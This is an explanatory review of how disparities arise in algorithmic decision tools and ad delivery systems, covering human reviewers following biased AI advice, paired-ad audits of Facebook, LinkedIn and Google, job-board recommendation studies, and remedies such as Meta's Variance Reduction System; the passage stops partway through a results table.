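Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked online participants to predict whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial, and showed some of them a risk tool's predictions. Those who saw the predictions were still less accurate than the tool alone, and participants were poor at judging how accurate they or the tool had been. Seeing the predictions also led people to estimate higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. The participants were not judges and their answers did not affect the defendants, but the experiment shows that people can use the same kind of advice differently for different groups.

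In more recent experiments on hiring, described in *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 occupations, half well paid and half poorly paid. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified: two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers excluded rounds in which participants chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants therefore chose either two white candidates and one non-white candidate, or one white candidate and two non-white candidates.

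Everyone first chose without advice, then received recommendations that appeared to come from an AI system. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves to control the bias. To set a realistic "moderate" level, they had three language models rank résumés by how closely the text matched a job description, and measured how often the models favoured white candidates. They also tested the same level of bias against white candidates, and advice that always favoured one group.

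| Advice | Well-paid jobs: advice favours white candidates | Well-paid jobs: participants favour white candidates | Poorly paid jobs: advice favours white candidates | Poorly paid jobs: participants favour white candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
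| Always favours white candidates | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% |
| Always favours non-white candidates | 0.0% | 9.3% | 0.0% | 13.8% |

With no advice or neutral advice, participants showed no significant preference by race. With moderately biased advice, they favoured each side about as often as the advice did. They resisted a little only when the advice was completely one-sided. In some conditions, the advice influenced even people who considered it poor.

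Participants had little reason to reject any single recommendation, because the four main candidates were equally qualified. The bias was visible only across many decisions, so a recruiter looking at one shortlist could not see it. The experiment therefore does not show that people would follow biased advice as closely if it favoured a clearly weaker candidate. Most participants also had little or no experience of hiring, and none had to work with the people they chose.

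These results matter because many employers rely on human review as a safeguard. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. The university also reports that bias fell by 13 percent when participants began with an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations. The evidence for this benefit is weak. Wilson and colleagues found a general effect of taking the test first, but none of their direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Participants' scores on the test also did not help predict their choices.

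The EU Policy Lab (2025), a research team at the European Commission, describes an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Human review did not filter out discriminatory advice, so the decisions depended heavily on the quality of the advice.

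### Using a tool in the wrong setting

A tool can be accurate where its developers built it and still produce unfair results elsewhere. Suppose developers build a bail tool in a county where 20 percent of defendants without a car miss court and 10 percent of those with a car do. The tool recommends release when predicted risk is below 15 percent, so it recommends release only for defendants with a car. If 20 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B have no car, it recommends release for 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B.

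A second county that adopts the tool runs a free bus to the courthouse, so only 10 percent of defendants miss court, whether or not they have a car. The tool still recommends release for 80 percent of defendants with cars and 50 percent of those without, because its training data, though accurate, described the first county. Judges who know about the bus could remove this gap by overriding the tool. If they followed its recommendations, they would release fewer defendants without cars even though both groups are equally likely to appear in court.

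People can also use a tool for a purpose its designers did not intend. Virginia introduced its scores for nonviolent offenders to keep low-risk people out of jail and prison, but overall incarceration did not fall. Stevenson and Doleac infer that judges treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher, which cancelled out the extra leniency for low-risk offenders. Because Black and young offenders tended to have higher scores, this use of the scores disadvantaged both groups.

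The reverse happened with a separate score for sex offenders, which Virginia introduced to allow longer sentences for those at high risk. After its introduction, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 24 percent shorter. Judges may have felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score. Nobody could have predicted either result from the tools' accuracy or the state's instructions.

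### When people reduce a tool's disparities

The best-known evidence that people can narrow a racial gap in an algorithm's recommendations comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate, with help from a score based on public records. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of these decisions and interviewed the staff for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If the county had followed the score alone, the rate of investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. Staff said they considered the family's whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limitations.

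The 20-point figure is hypothetical, because the county never let the score decide every case. A smaller gap does not prove the decisions were better. Staff could have narrowed it by overlooking Black children who were in danger, or by investigating white families without good reason.

In a later trial with a sample of 4,681, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) randomly varied whether child-protection workers had access to an algorithm when deciding which cases to investigate. Access to the algorithm reduced agencies' surveillance of Black children, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 percent. Hospitalisations related to maltreatment fell most among disadvantaged groups, so the reduced surveillance does not seem to have made children less safe.

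This trial compared people with and without a tool, whereas the Allegheny study compared people who had a tool with the tool alone. Grimon and Mills's calculations suggest that workers and the algorithm together would be more effective and fairer than the algorithm alone. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the algorithm led them to pay more attention to information that complemented its score.

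### What separates helpful review from harmful review?

Reviewers are most likely to help when they have relevant information that the tool lacks. Suppose a child-protection score rises with the number of past calls about a family, and two families have three calls each. A worker who reads the records may find that all three calls about one family describe the same incident. If such duplicate calls are more common for Black families, discounting them will narrow the racial gap and make the decisions more accurate. Participants in the hiring experiment had no comparable information, because the four main candidates were equally qualified.

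Human review can still widen a gap if reviewers use their discretion inconsistently. In the two-county Kentucky example, the judges together rejected 20 percent of recommendations. If each had rejected 20 percent, they would have released the same total number of people, but the release rate would have been 80 percent for both racial groups. Giving one judge more training, or pressing the other harder to follow the recommendations, could therefore widen or narrow the racial gap without changing either judge's attitude to race.

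Reviewers' aims also affect outcomes. Virginia's judges reduced the scores' effect on young people because they thought youth deserved leniency, but they gave Black offenders longer sentences than white offenders with the same score. The same people using the same tool can thus narrow one disparity and leave another in place. None of these studies varied reviewers' knowledge, consistency and aims separately in a real workplace, so it is uncertain how much each contributes.

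## How can an investigator tell which source caused a disparity?

A measured gap between groups does not show what caused it, because different sources can produce the same numbers. For *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) created 1,000 simulated users, each a web browser with no history. They randomly set half to male and half to female on Google's Ad Settings page, sent them all to the same 100 employment websites, and then recorded the ads Google placed on the Times of India's website. Two ads for a career-coaching service, which promoted executive jobs paying over $200,000, appeared 1,852 times to male profiles and 318 to female ones.

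To rule out chance, the researchers used a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "male" and "female" many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. Suppose there are four male and four female profiles, and every male profile sees an ad more often than any female profile does. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight profiles as male, and only one gives this result, so its probability by chance is 1 in 70. In the real experiment, the researchers trained a program on the ads shown to 900 of the profiles, and it correctly identified the gender of 93 percent of the other 100 from their ads. The probability of doing this well by chance was below 1 in 20,000.

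Because the researchers had assigned gender at random, they could conclude that the gender setting caused the difference. But they could not tell who was responsible, and wrote, "We cannot assign blame." When they repeated the experiment that July, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times, always to male profiles. That was too few appearances for a statistically significant result.

In a follow-up, *Discrimination in Online Advertising*, Datta, Datta and colleagues (2018) listed the possible causes. Google could have directed the ads to men. The coaching service could have asked to target men, or people with characteristics more common among men. Rival advertisers could have outbid it to reach women, as Google suggested. Google's system could have learned from earlier users' clicks that men were more likely to respond. Several of these could have happened together.

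The coaching service denied targeting by gender and said it had sought highly paid people over 45 with executive experience. Among real people, those criteria would produce a mostly male audience, but the simulated users had no jobs or incomes and had all behaved identically, so real differences in pay or experience could not explain the gap. Google's system could still have used gender to predict these characteristics. The follow-up also found that Google's review process did not stop advertisers from targeting job ads by gender, so deliberate targeting was possible, but there was no evidence that the service had done it.

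### Changing one thing at a time

An investigator can test for a particular source by changing something that should affect the gap only if that source is at work, while keeping everything else the same. Ali and colleagues' budget experiment tested for the effect of price this way, but the other sources need different tests.

| Suspected source | Test | Result that points to this source | Access needed |
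|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Before release, give the model matched cases from different groups, then correct the data and refit it to the same target | A gap exists before release and shrinks when the data improve | The model and its training data |
| Objective | Refit the same data to another target | The gap changes with the target | Training records that include both targets |
| Price | Run the same ad for the same audience with different budgets | The audience changes with the budget | An advertiser's account |
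| User feedback and loops | Compare results at launch with later results, or show items in random order | The gap grows after launch, or shrinks when the order is random | Test accounts for the first, the platform's cooperation for the second |
| Human use | Compare each recommendation with the final decision | People reject the advice more often for one group | Records of both for the same cases |

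An investigator can test a model on matched cases, which are alike in every relevant respect except group. For example, an employer might give its model two résumés that are identical except that one lists the captaincy of a women's chess team and the other that of a men's team. If the model scores them differently before release, the market, new clicks and recruiters cannot be responsible. The cause could still be the data or the objective, so the employer has to change one while keeping the other fixed. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they changed the target of a health-care model but kept the same patients.

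Matched cases can also fail to reveal a data problem. A model trained on few women's résumés may give both résumés in a matched pair the same score and still misjudge women more often than men. The employer should therefore also compare the model's error rates for real men and women.

An investigator can separate the effect of a ranking from users' preferences by showing the results in random order. Suppose the designers' website normally shows Anna above Bella, and Anna gets 60 clicks per 1,000 visits while Bella gets 40. When the site shows the two in random order to some visitors, Anna gets 52 clicks per 1,000 visits and Bella gets 48. The usual order therefore accounts for 16 clicks of the original 20-click gap, and clients' preferences account for the other four.

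If investigators cannot run an experiment, they can sometimes use a change that somebody else made. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* gives the hypothetical example of academic journals that start hiding authors' names from reviewers. Suppose women's share of published papers rises from 30 to 36 percent at these journals, and from 31 to 33 percent at journals that continue to show names. The rise at the second group suggests that the share would have risen by two points anyway, so the estimated effect of hiding names is four points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It can mislead if something else changed at the same time, for instance if new editors introduced the policy and also encouraged more women to submit papers.

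### Paired ads for similar jobs

An outside investigator cannot change a platform's code but can buy two ads and compare how the platform delivers them. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) name four possible sources of a skewed audience: whom the advertiser targets, the platform's system for deciding who sees each ad, the goal the advertiser chooses, and outside conditions such as who is online and how much rivals bid. They wanted to isolate the effect of the platform's system.

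Imana and colleagues ran two job ads at the same time, with the same budget, goal and target audience, so that outside conditions would affect both equally. Ali and colleagues had already done this with different kinds of job, but a platform could reply that it had shown lumber jobs mostly to men because more men were qualified for them, and American law lets employers show a preference based on genuine job requirements. Imana and colleagues therefore chose pairs of jobs that needed similar qualifications but had different proportions of women in the existing workforce.

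One pair of ads sought delivery drivers for the pizza chain Domino's and the grocery service Instacart. About 98 percent of Domino's drivers were men, according to a company report from Britain, while more than half of Instacart's were women. If the platform showed the Instacart ad to relatively more women, drivers' qualifications could not explain the difference. The other pairs advertised for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealership and a jeweller.

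The researchers ran each pair on both Facebook and LinkedIn. LinkedIn reported viewers' county but not their gender, so the researchers targeted men in half of North Carolina's counties and women in the other half, then inferred gender from location, much as Ali and colleagues had inferred race. Swapping the halves doubled the number of audiences on which they could repeat the tests.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

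Two ads rarely reach exactly the same proportion of women, even if the platform treats them alike. To judge whether a difference is too large to be chance, Imana and colleagues calculated

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are women's shares of the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of impressions, and p is women's share of both audiences combined. The bottom of the fraction estimates how much the two shares would typically differ by chance.

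Suppose women receive 45 percent of 1,000 impressions for the Domino's ad and 52 percent of 1,000 for the Instacart ad. Their combined share is 48.5 percent, so

z = (0.52 − 0.45) / √[0.485 × 0.515 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] = 0.07 / 0.0224 ≈ 3.1.

If the platform treated the ads alike, about 5 percent of tests would produce a z-score further from zero than 1.96, and about 2 in 1,000 would produce one further than 3.1. The difference is statistically significant by the usual 5 percent standard.

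The formula assumes that every impression is independent, which is doubtful if the same people see an ad several times. In the extreme case, repeat impressions add no information. Two impressions per person would then leave the example with only 500 independent observations per ad, and z would fall to 2.2. With four per person, z would fall to 1.6 and no longer be significant. Only the platform has records of who saw each ad, so outside investigators cannot fully check the assumption. Datta and colleagues used a permutation test partly to avoid making it.

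If z is large and the impressions are close to independent, chance is an unlikely explanation. The paired design also makes it hard to attribute the disparity to rivals' bids or the number of women online. The remaining explanation is that the platform handled the two ads differently, which could be because of old data, its objective or users' first responses to the ads. The test does not identify which of these was responsible, or show that 52 percent is the right share or that anyone meant to discriminate.

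Paired ads can also miss a disparity that affects both ads. If women are expensive to reach and make up only 30 percent of both audiences, z is zero. The method is designed to cancel out the effect of prices, so it cannot detect the crowding out that Lambrecht and Tucker suspected with the STEM ad.

### Different results on Facebook and LinkedIn

Imana and colleagues ran each pair of job ads on three audiences. On Facebook, they tried the goals of conversion (finding people likely to take an action such as applying) and reach (showing the ad to as many people as possible). On LinkedIn, they used only the goal of getting applicants.

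| Job | Employers compared, with women's share of the workforce | Facebook, conversion | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2%), Instacart (over 50%) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19%), Netflix (35%) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18%), Reeds Jewelers (62%) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

*The last three columns give the number of trials with a statistically significant difference between the two audiences. The Nvidia figure covers all its employees, the Netflix figure covers technical jobs, and the sales figures are for car dealerships and jewellery stores in general.*

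When the advertiser chose the conversion goal, Facebook showed the ad from the employer or industry that already had more women to a relatively more female audience. The gaps were smaller with the reach goal but did not disappear. Choosing the conversion goal therefore seems to have increased the skew without being its only source.

LinkedIn's one significant result was just above the threshold, with a z-score of about 2.2, and the paper reports its direction inconsistently. The result could easily be due to chance, because nine independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 37 percent chance of producing at least one significant result even if the platform treats all its ads alike.

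The LinkedIn trials were small, so they could have missed a modest skew. In one, women made up 49 percent of the identified audience for the Domino's ad and 54 percent for the Instacart ad. With 474 and 426 identified impressions, that gap was not statistically significant (z = 1.6), but it would have been with 1,000 impressions per ad. LinkedIn also withheld the location of 31 to 44 percent of impressions in this set of trials because it does not report counties where very few people saw an ad. Small samples do not explain the whole contrast with Facebook, where the z-scores for the sales jobs were 11 or more.

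Equally qualified people may also differ in their interest in a job. Women may have been more interested in working for Instacart than for Domino's, in which case accurate click predictions would have skewed the audience. Imana and colleagues count this as bias because they accept differences based on qualifications but not on predicted engagement. The same skew might not be bias if an ad should go to whoever is most likely to respond.

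### Paired ads for colleges

The same researchers later studied race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024). They paired for-profit colleges with public ones. Black people made up 25 percent of students at for-profit colleges and 14 percent at public ones. Studies have linked for-profit colleges to higher rates of loan default and lower earnings, so seeing more of their ads could be a disadvantage.

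The researchers chose colleges that were not very selective and offered online degrees, which reduced the influence of applicants' grades and locations. For example, they compared Strayer University, where 79 percent of students were Black, with Colorado State University, where 7 percent were. The target audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white people. The researchers also counted the people who saw each ad instead of the number of times it was shown, so repeat views by the same person didn't count.

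The researchers first used ads with similar text and pictures of a campus or logo. In all six tests, Black people made up a larger share of the audience for the for-profit college, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The exception involved the two colleges whose proportions of Black students were closest.

The researchers then used pictures from the colleges' own advertising, with a Black student for each for-profit college and a white student for each public one. In the example they give, the gap between Strayer and Colorado State rose from 7 to 11 percentage points. The gap had existed without the students' faces, so the pictures could not have been its only cause. But the colleges' names and websites still differed, so Meta's system could have used data about the people who had responded to each college before.

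In a third set of tests, they advertised three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment, and compared each with a public university. Black people made up 52 percent of the audience for DeVry University's ad and 44 percent for Colorado State's. The private university's ad reached a larger share of Black people in all three pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in two. So a private university could target Black and white people equally and still reach a different racial mix from a public university that did the same.

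In an audit of Meta published in 2025, Imana and colleagues adapted the paired-ad method to isolate one component, the adjustment Meta had introduced to reduce skew in some kinds of ad. Investigators can therefore use the method to test part of a platform's system as well as the whole.

### Job recommendations at launch and later

Investigators can also pair job seekers instead of employers' ads. For *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) invented pairs of job seekers who had the same experience and wanted the same kind of job in the same city, but differed in gender and name. They placed 2,240 of these profiles on China's four largest job boards and recorded which jobs each board recommended.

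For each pair, 87.6 percent of the recommended jobs were the same. Jobs shown only to men paid 1.5 percent more than jobs shown only to women and more often mentioned leadership or night work. Those shown only to women more often mentioned patience, flexible hours or physical appearance. With the shared jobs included, the pay gap was 0.2 percent.

To find the source of the differences, Zhang and Kuhn controlled what information each job board had about a profile. They collected the first recommendations as soon as they published the profile, before they had used it to apply for any jobs and before recruiters had time to react. Two weeks later, recruiters could have viewed the profile, but Zhang and Kuhn still had not used it to apply for a job. The researchers then used it to apply for the top ten recommended jobs, and did so again two and four weeks later.

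| Stage | What the board could know about the profile | Recommendations unique to each member of a pair | Extra stereotypically female wording in women's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Its contents | 9.7% | Just over 0.04 standard deviations |
| Two weeks later, before applying | Its contents and recruiters' reactions | 12.2% | About 0.07 |
| After the third set of applications | Its contents, recruiters' reactions and its own applications | 17.6% | Just over 0.10 |

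The profiles differed only in gender, so the boards must have used gender to produce the differences at launch, which Chinese law allows. The count of unique jobs is weaker evidence by itself, since a board might also give two men with identical profiles slightly different lists. Zhang and Kuhn therefore looked for consistent differences in the content of the jobs.

Zhang and Kuhn attribute essentially all the gaps to how profiles were matched with jobs at launch. Among the jobs that only one member of a pair saw, the differences between men's and women's jobs were about as large at launch as over the whole experiment. But these unique jobs became a much larger share of the recommendations. When the shared jobs are included, the gap in stereotypically female wording at launch was less than half its final size. By this measure, what happened after launch mattered more than their conclusion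 suggests, although the other gaps, such as those in pay and experience, did not grow significantly.

The evidence on what caused this growth is mixed. When recruiters viewed a pair of profiles more often, the two profiles' later recommendations differed more, which suggests that the boards used recruiters' reactions. But the increase in stereotypically female wording during the first two weeks was not quite statistically significant. Zhang and Kuhn also compared recommendations just before and just after the profiles applied for jobs, when recruiters had only seconds to react. The two profiles' lists differed more afterwards, but pay, wording and the other characteristics did not change significantly. The effect of the profiles' own applications is therefore uncertain.

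A comparison with launch can separate reactions to a new profile from what the job board already knew, but it cannot separate the board's older sources of information from one another. For example, a board might have learned from past applications that women often choose jobs with flexible hours, and built this into its matching system. It would then show more of these jobs to a new female profile immediately, and Zhang and Kuhn would attribute the effect to matching on the profile's contents, even though other users' behaviour had produced it.

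Studies of this kind may also underestimate the disparity that real people face. *Testing discrimination in practice* explains that they mainly test whether a decision-maker uses a characteristic such as gender directly, because they keep most related details the same. Zhang and Kuhn, for example, gave the man and woman in each pair the same current wage. If real women earn less than equally capable men and a job board uses current wages to choose which jobs to recommend, the gap in recommended pay could be larger than the one they measured.

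### Why shares of the blame may not add up

When two sources interact, there may be no single correct way to divide a disparity between them. Suppose a job ad always reaches men because it is worth $0.25 per 1,000 impressions and the best rival bid is $0.20. For women, the platform may underestimate the ad's value, shops may bid more, or both.

| | Best rival bid for women: $0.20 | Best rival bid for women: $0.24 |
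|---|---|---|
| Platform correctly values the ad at $0.25 | Women see the ad | Women see the ad |
| Platform wrongly values the ad at $0.22 | Women see the ad | Women do not see the ad |

The platform's prediction error and the higher rival bid together exclude all women, but neither excludes any by itself. If an investigator starts with both problems and corrects either one, the whole gap disappears, so that source appears to be 100 percent responsible. If the investigator starts with neither problem and adds only one, it has no effect. Splitting the blame equally would be a convention rather than a test result. An investigator who tested all four combinations would at least see that the sources interact.

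Predicted relevance is particularly hard to separate by source because it combines old data with new clicks. An investigator cannot find the effect of the new clicks by subtracting the effect of the old data, because the old data helped determine who saw the ad and could click on it.

In their study of Google ads for a state agency's business website, Corpus and Koenecke discuss three of the main causes of skew: predicted relevance, competition between advertisers and differences in how often groups usually respond. These causes overlap. If women click less often on a certain kind of ad, an accurate prediction of relevance will be lower for them, so the resulting skew could be attributed to either users' behaviour or the platform's prediction.

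Outsiders can rarely separate such causes because they do not see the bids or the platform's estimate for each user. Even the group totals may be incomplete, because Google does not assign a gender to every user. Corpus and Koenecke point out that it may be less likely to assign one to poorer people, who tend to leave less information online, and to non-binary people. An audit that counts only users labelled male or female could miss a disparity affecting those without a label.

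Cost also limits how many explanations outsiders can test. The audit of job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn took months to prepare and cost almost $5,000, although it covered only three kinds of job. Repeating every test at several budgets, with different pictures and on more audiences, would multiply the cost.

A platform could do much more with its own records. It could rerun past auctions with lower rival bids to reach women, then rerun them with the original bids and corrected predictions. This would show which auctions the ad would have won under each change. The platform would still have to estimate whether the new viewers would have clicked and how their responses would have changed its later decisions.

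## Does the source change the remedy and who is responsible?

A remedy works only if it changes the cause of the disparity. The health-care algorithm's manufacturer reduced its bias by replacing the target, the home-repair platform narrowed its ratings gap by changing the rating scale, and an employer can use exploration to learn about the kinds of applicants it has seldom interviewed. None of these would help an employer whose job ad isn't shown to women because shops bid more to reach them. In the invented auction for the careers website, better training data would not have changed the outcome, because the platform already predicted women's clicks correctly.

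### Removing sex and age from the inputs

One remedy for sex discrimination is to remove people's sex from the algorithm's inputs. Facebook tried this after the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued it over housing ads in 2018. The case partly concerned Lookalike Audiences, a tool that finds users who resemble the people on an advertiser's list, such as its customers. Under a 2019 settlement, Facebook replaced this tool for housing, job and credit ads with Special Ad Audiences, which worked the same way but ignored age, gender, postcode, religious and political views, and several other profile details.

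In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the new tool produced less skewed audiences. They used New York voter records to make lists of 10,000 people with different proportions of men, and had Facebook build one audience from each list with the old tool and another with the new one. They then ran the same ad for Google's search engine to both audiences. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1 percent of the ad's audience with the old tool and 91.2 percent with the new one. When it contained only men, men made up over 99 percent with the old tool and over 95 percent with the new one. Lists of people aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of about 22 with either tool.

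The researchers tested for racial skew by building audiences from lists of 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters in North Carolina, then estimating how many people on much larger lists of Black and white voters were in each audience.

| Starting list | Tool | Share of the large Black list included | Share of the large white list included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
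| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this test the racial gap was at least as large with the new tool, although it was slightly smaller over 20 repetitions. Most people in the audiences were not on the voter lists, so the figures only suggest that the audiences as a whole were similarly skewed.

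The remedy failed because other information can stand in for the missing attribute. Suppose half of a platform's users are women, and 60 percent of women but only 10 percent of men follow a certain page. An algorithm that selects the page's followers gets an audience that is 86 percent women (60 out of 70). If a second page has the same pattern and people choose the two pages independently, 97 percent of those who follow both are women, and Facebook has far more than two such clues.

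The new tool could easily mislead an employer. Sapiezynski and colleagues identified Facebook employees by email address, built a Special Ad audience from them, and advertised a job-search site to that audience. Men made up 88 percent of the people who saw the ad, compared with 54 percent when the audience was built from a list of random Americans.

The tool also affected only who was eligible to see an ad. When the researchers advertised to the audience built from random Americans, women made up 72 percent of those who saw an ad for supermarket jobs, and men made up 66 percent of those who saw one for artificial intelligence jobs. A balanced audience would not have prevented this skew, because it arose later, when Facebook chose which eligible users to show each ad.

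Removing an attribute can work when it is the only difference between people. If the Chinese job boards described earlier had ignored gender and names, they would have had no basis for treating the invented men and women differently at launch. But real men and women also differ in their work histories, pay and interests. Facebook kept its promise, which covered the tool's inputs but not its results. Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse the company of breaking its settlement or building the tool incorrectly.

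### Correcting delivery itself

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms for delivering housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta settled by agreeing to stop using its Special Ad Audiences tool for housing ads, build a system to reduce disparities in delivery, and pay $115,054, the largest civil penalty available. Meta launched that system, called the Variance Reduction System, for American housing ads in January 2023. By October it had extended the system to job and credit ads, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* by Austin (2023), then Meta's vice president of civil rights.

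The system compares two sets of proportions. The eligible ratio is each group's share of all the ads that Meta recently showed to people in the advertiser's chosen audience. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions for this particular ad. For each ad,

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50 percent, but men get 600 of an ad's first 1,000 impressions. The variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, or 10 percent, so Meta would have to move 100 of the 1,000 impressions from men to women to match the eligible ratio.

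Meta's system does this by changing the ad's bids. In the earlier auction, the careers ad was worth $0.334 per 1,000 impressions to women and lost to a rival worth $0.40. If Meta multiplied the careers website's bid by 1.25, the ad would be worth about $0.42 and would win. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) says the aim is to reduce variance "no matter the cause". The same adjustment could offset high prices, a wrong prediction of relevance or a real difference in click rates. It would not correct a wrong prediction, however, so Meta would have to keep adjusting the bids for every ad.

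The part of the system that adjusts bids receives the overall variance and a numerical summary of the user who might see the ad, but not any individual's sex or race. It can shift delivery between groups only if that summary correlates with group membership, so it seems to depend on the same correlations that made Special Ad Audiences ineffective. To measure the results by race, Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and where they live.

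### Compliance and its costs

Meta met the settlement's targets for housing ads with at least 300 impressions from May to August 2024, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). The targets require a certain percentage of housing ads to stay within a variance limit.

| Group and variance limit | Required share of ads | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
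| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Guidehouse, a consultancy, worked from totals that Meta supplied. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse also tested the calculations on artificial data but did not run its own ads.

Imana and colleagues ran each of their six ads with and without Meta's variance reduction system, which they switched on by declaring an ad to be about housing. With it on, racial variance fell below 10 percent in all 18 tests and below 5 percent in 15 of them. This agrees with Meta's reports, but the test was slightly circular. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of ads the system had already adjusted. Those ads were therefore likely to look close to the target ratios.

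The system also made ads less efficient. Across 36 comparisons with a fixed budget, each ad reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average when it was on, and the cost per person reached rose by 12 percent. In four of six tests with a hair product ad, the ad reached fewer people in both of the groups compared. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down. For example, if an ad that used to reach 500 women and 300 men now reaches 280 of each, the gap closes without either group being better off.

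The settlement permits this, because it sets no minimum for the total audience. It also counts impressions instead of people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance by sex. And it gives a campaign with a thousand impressions the same weight as one with a million. Imana and colleagues examined a sample of 32,867 political ads, which they used because Meta publishes data on them, and found that the largest 19 percent received 78.9 percent of impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 10 percent target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers do not report that Meta has done so.

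The correction appeared much weaker for job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. The hair-product ad was expected to reach mostly Black users, and without the system they received 60 to 65 percent of impressions. Their share was 43 to 44 percent when the researchers labelled the ad as housing, and 55 to 60 percent when they labelled it as employment or credit. This was only one ad, tested on three audiences, but it suggests that employers cannot assume the system corrects their ads as much as it corrects landlords' ads.

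In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) uses this audit to propose minimum standards, including measuring how many people see an ad, covering large campaigns, and giving outside auditors enough data to check the results. She also criticises Meta for correcting only by race and gender, which would leave any skew by disability or national origin in place.

Court oversight of Meta's compliance was due to last until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. Corpus and Koenecke, whose paper appeared that month, describe the system as still operating. Unless the court extended the settlement, Meta is now free to change or drop the system, but it is unclear whether it has done so.

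### The rule against a balanced campaign

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, which they call budget splitting. They divided $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most of the 36 comparisons with Meta's system, every group saw more of the ads for the same money. Fairness therefore does not require the higher cost of Meta's system.

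But an employer that wants to do this itself faces the same legal obstacle as Lambrecht and Tucker. They had hoped to use separate campaigns to control how many men and women saw their STEM-careers ad, but Facebook's rules against employment discrimination did not allow targeting by sex.

Suppose 1,000 ad impressions cost $0.25 for men and $0.40 for women. An employer with $10 could spend $3.85 on men and $6.15 on women, and each group would get about 15,400 impressions. If a rule requires the employer to treat men and women identically, it cannot set separate budgets, and the platform may spend the whole $10 on the cheaper impressions, so that only men see the ad.

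The rule is useful because without it an employer could run only the men's campaign, and a platform that reviews ads one at a time might not notice. According to Austin, Meta bars advertisers in the United States, Canada and some European countries from targeting housing, job or credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. A platform could keep the ban and still allow balanced campaigns if it split the budget itself, or if it approved a men's campaign only when linked to an equivalent one for women. Whether an employer could lawfully set different budgets for each sex is a separate question, since anti-discrimination law often restricts using sex in a decision even for a benign purpose.

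### When many users have no label

Advertisers outside these regulated fields can split their budgets between groups, but they may not know which group many users belong to. Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and does not let advertisers target the unknown group alone. If an advertiser runs one campaign for men and one for women, the two campaigns exclude everyone labeled unknown.

Corpus and Koenecke tested a way around this in their 2026 study with the state agency that advertised help for business owners. For six weeks in early 2025, they alternated between two pairs of campaigns. In the first pair, one campaign targeted women and the other targeted men and users whose gender was unknown. The second pair grouped the unknown users with women instead. The researchers split the budget equally between the campaigns that included men and those that included women. They compared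 the results with those of the agency's original campaigns, which ran for 31 weeks in 2024 without targeting by gender.

| Whom each campaign targeted | Men's share of spending, click goal | Men's share of impressions, click goal | Men's share of impressions, website-activity goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (original) | 56.3% | 55.0% | 48.6% |
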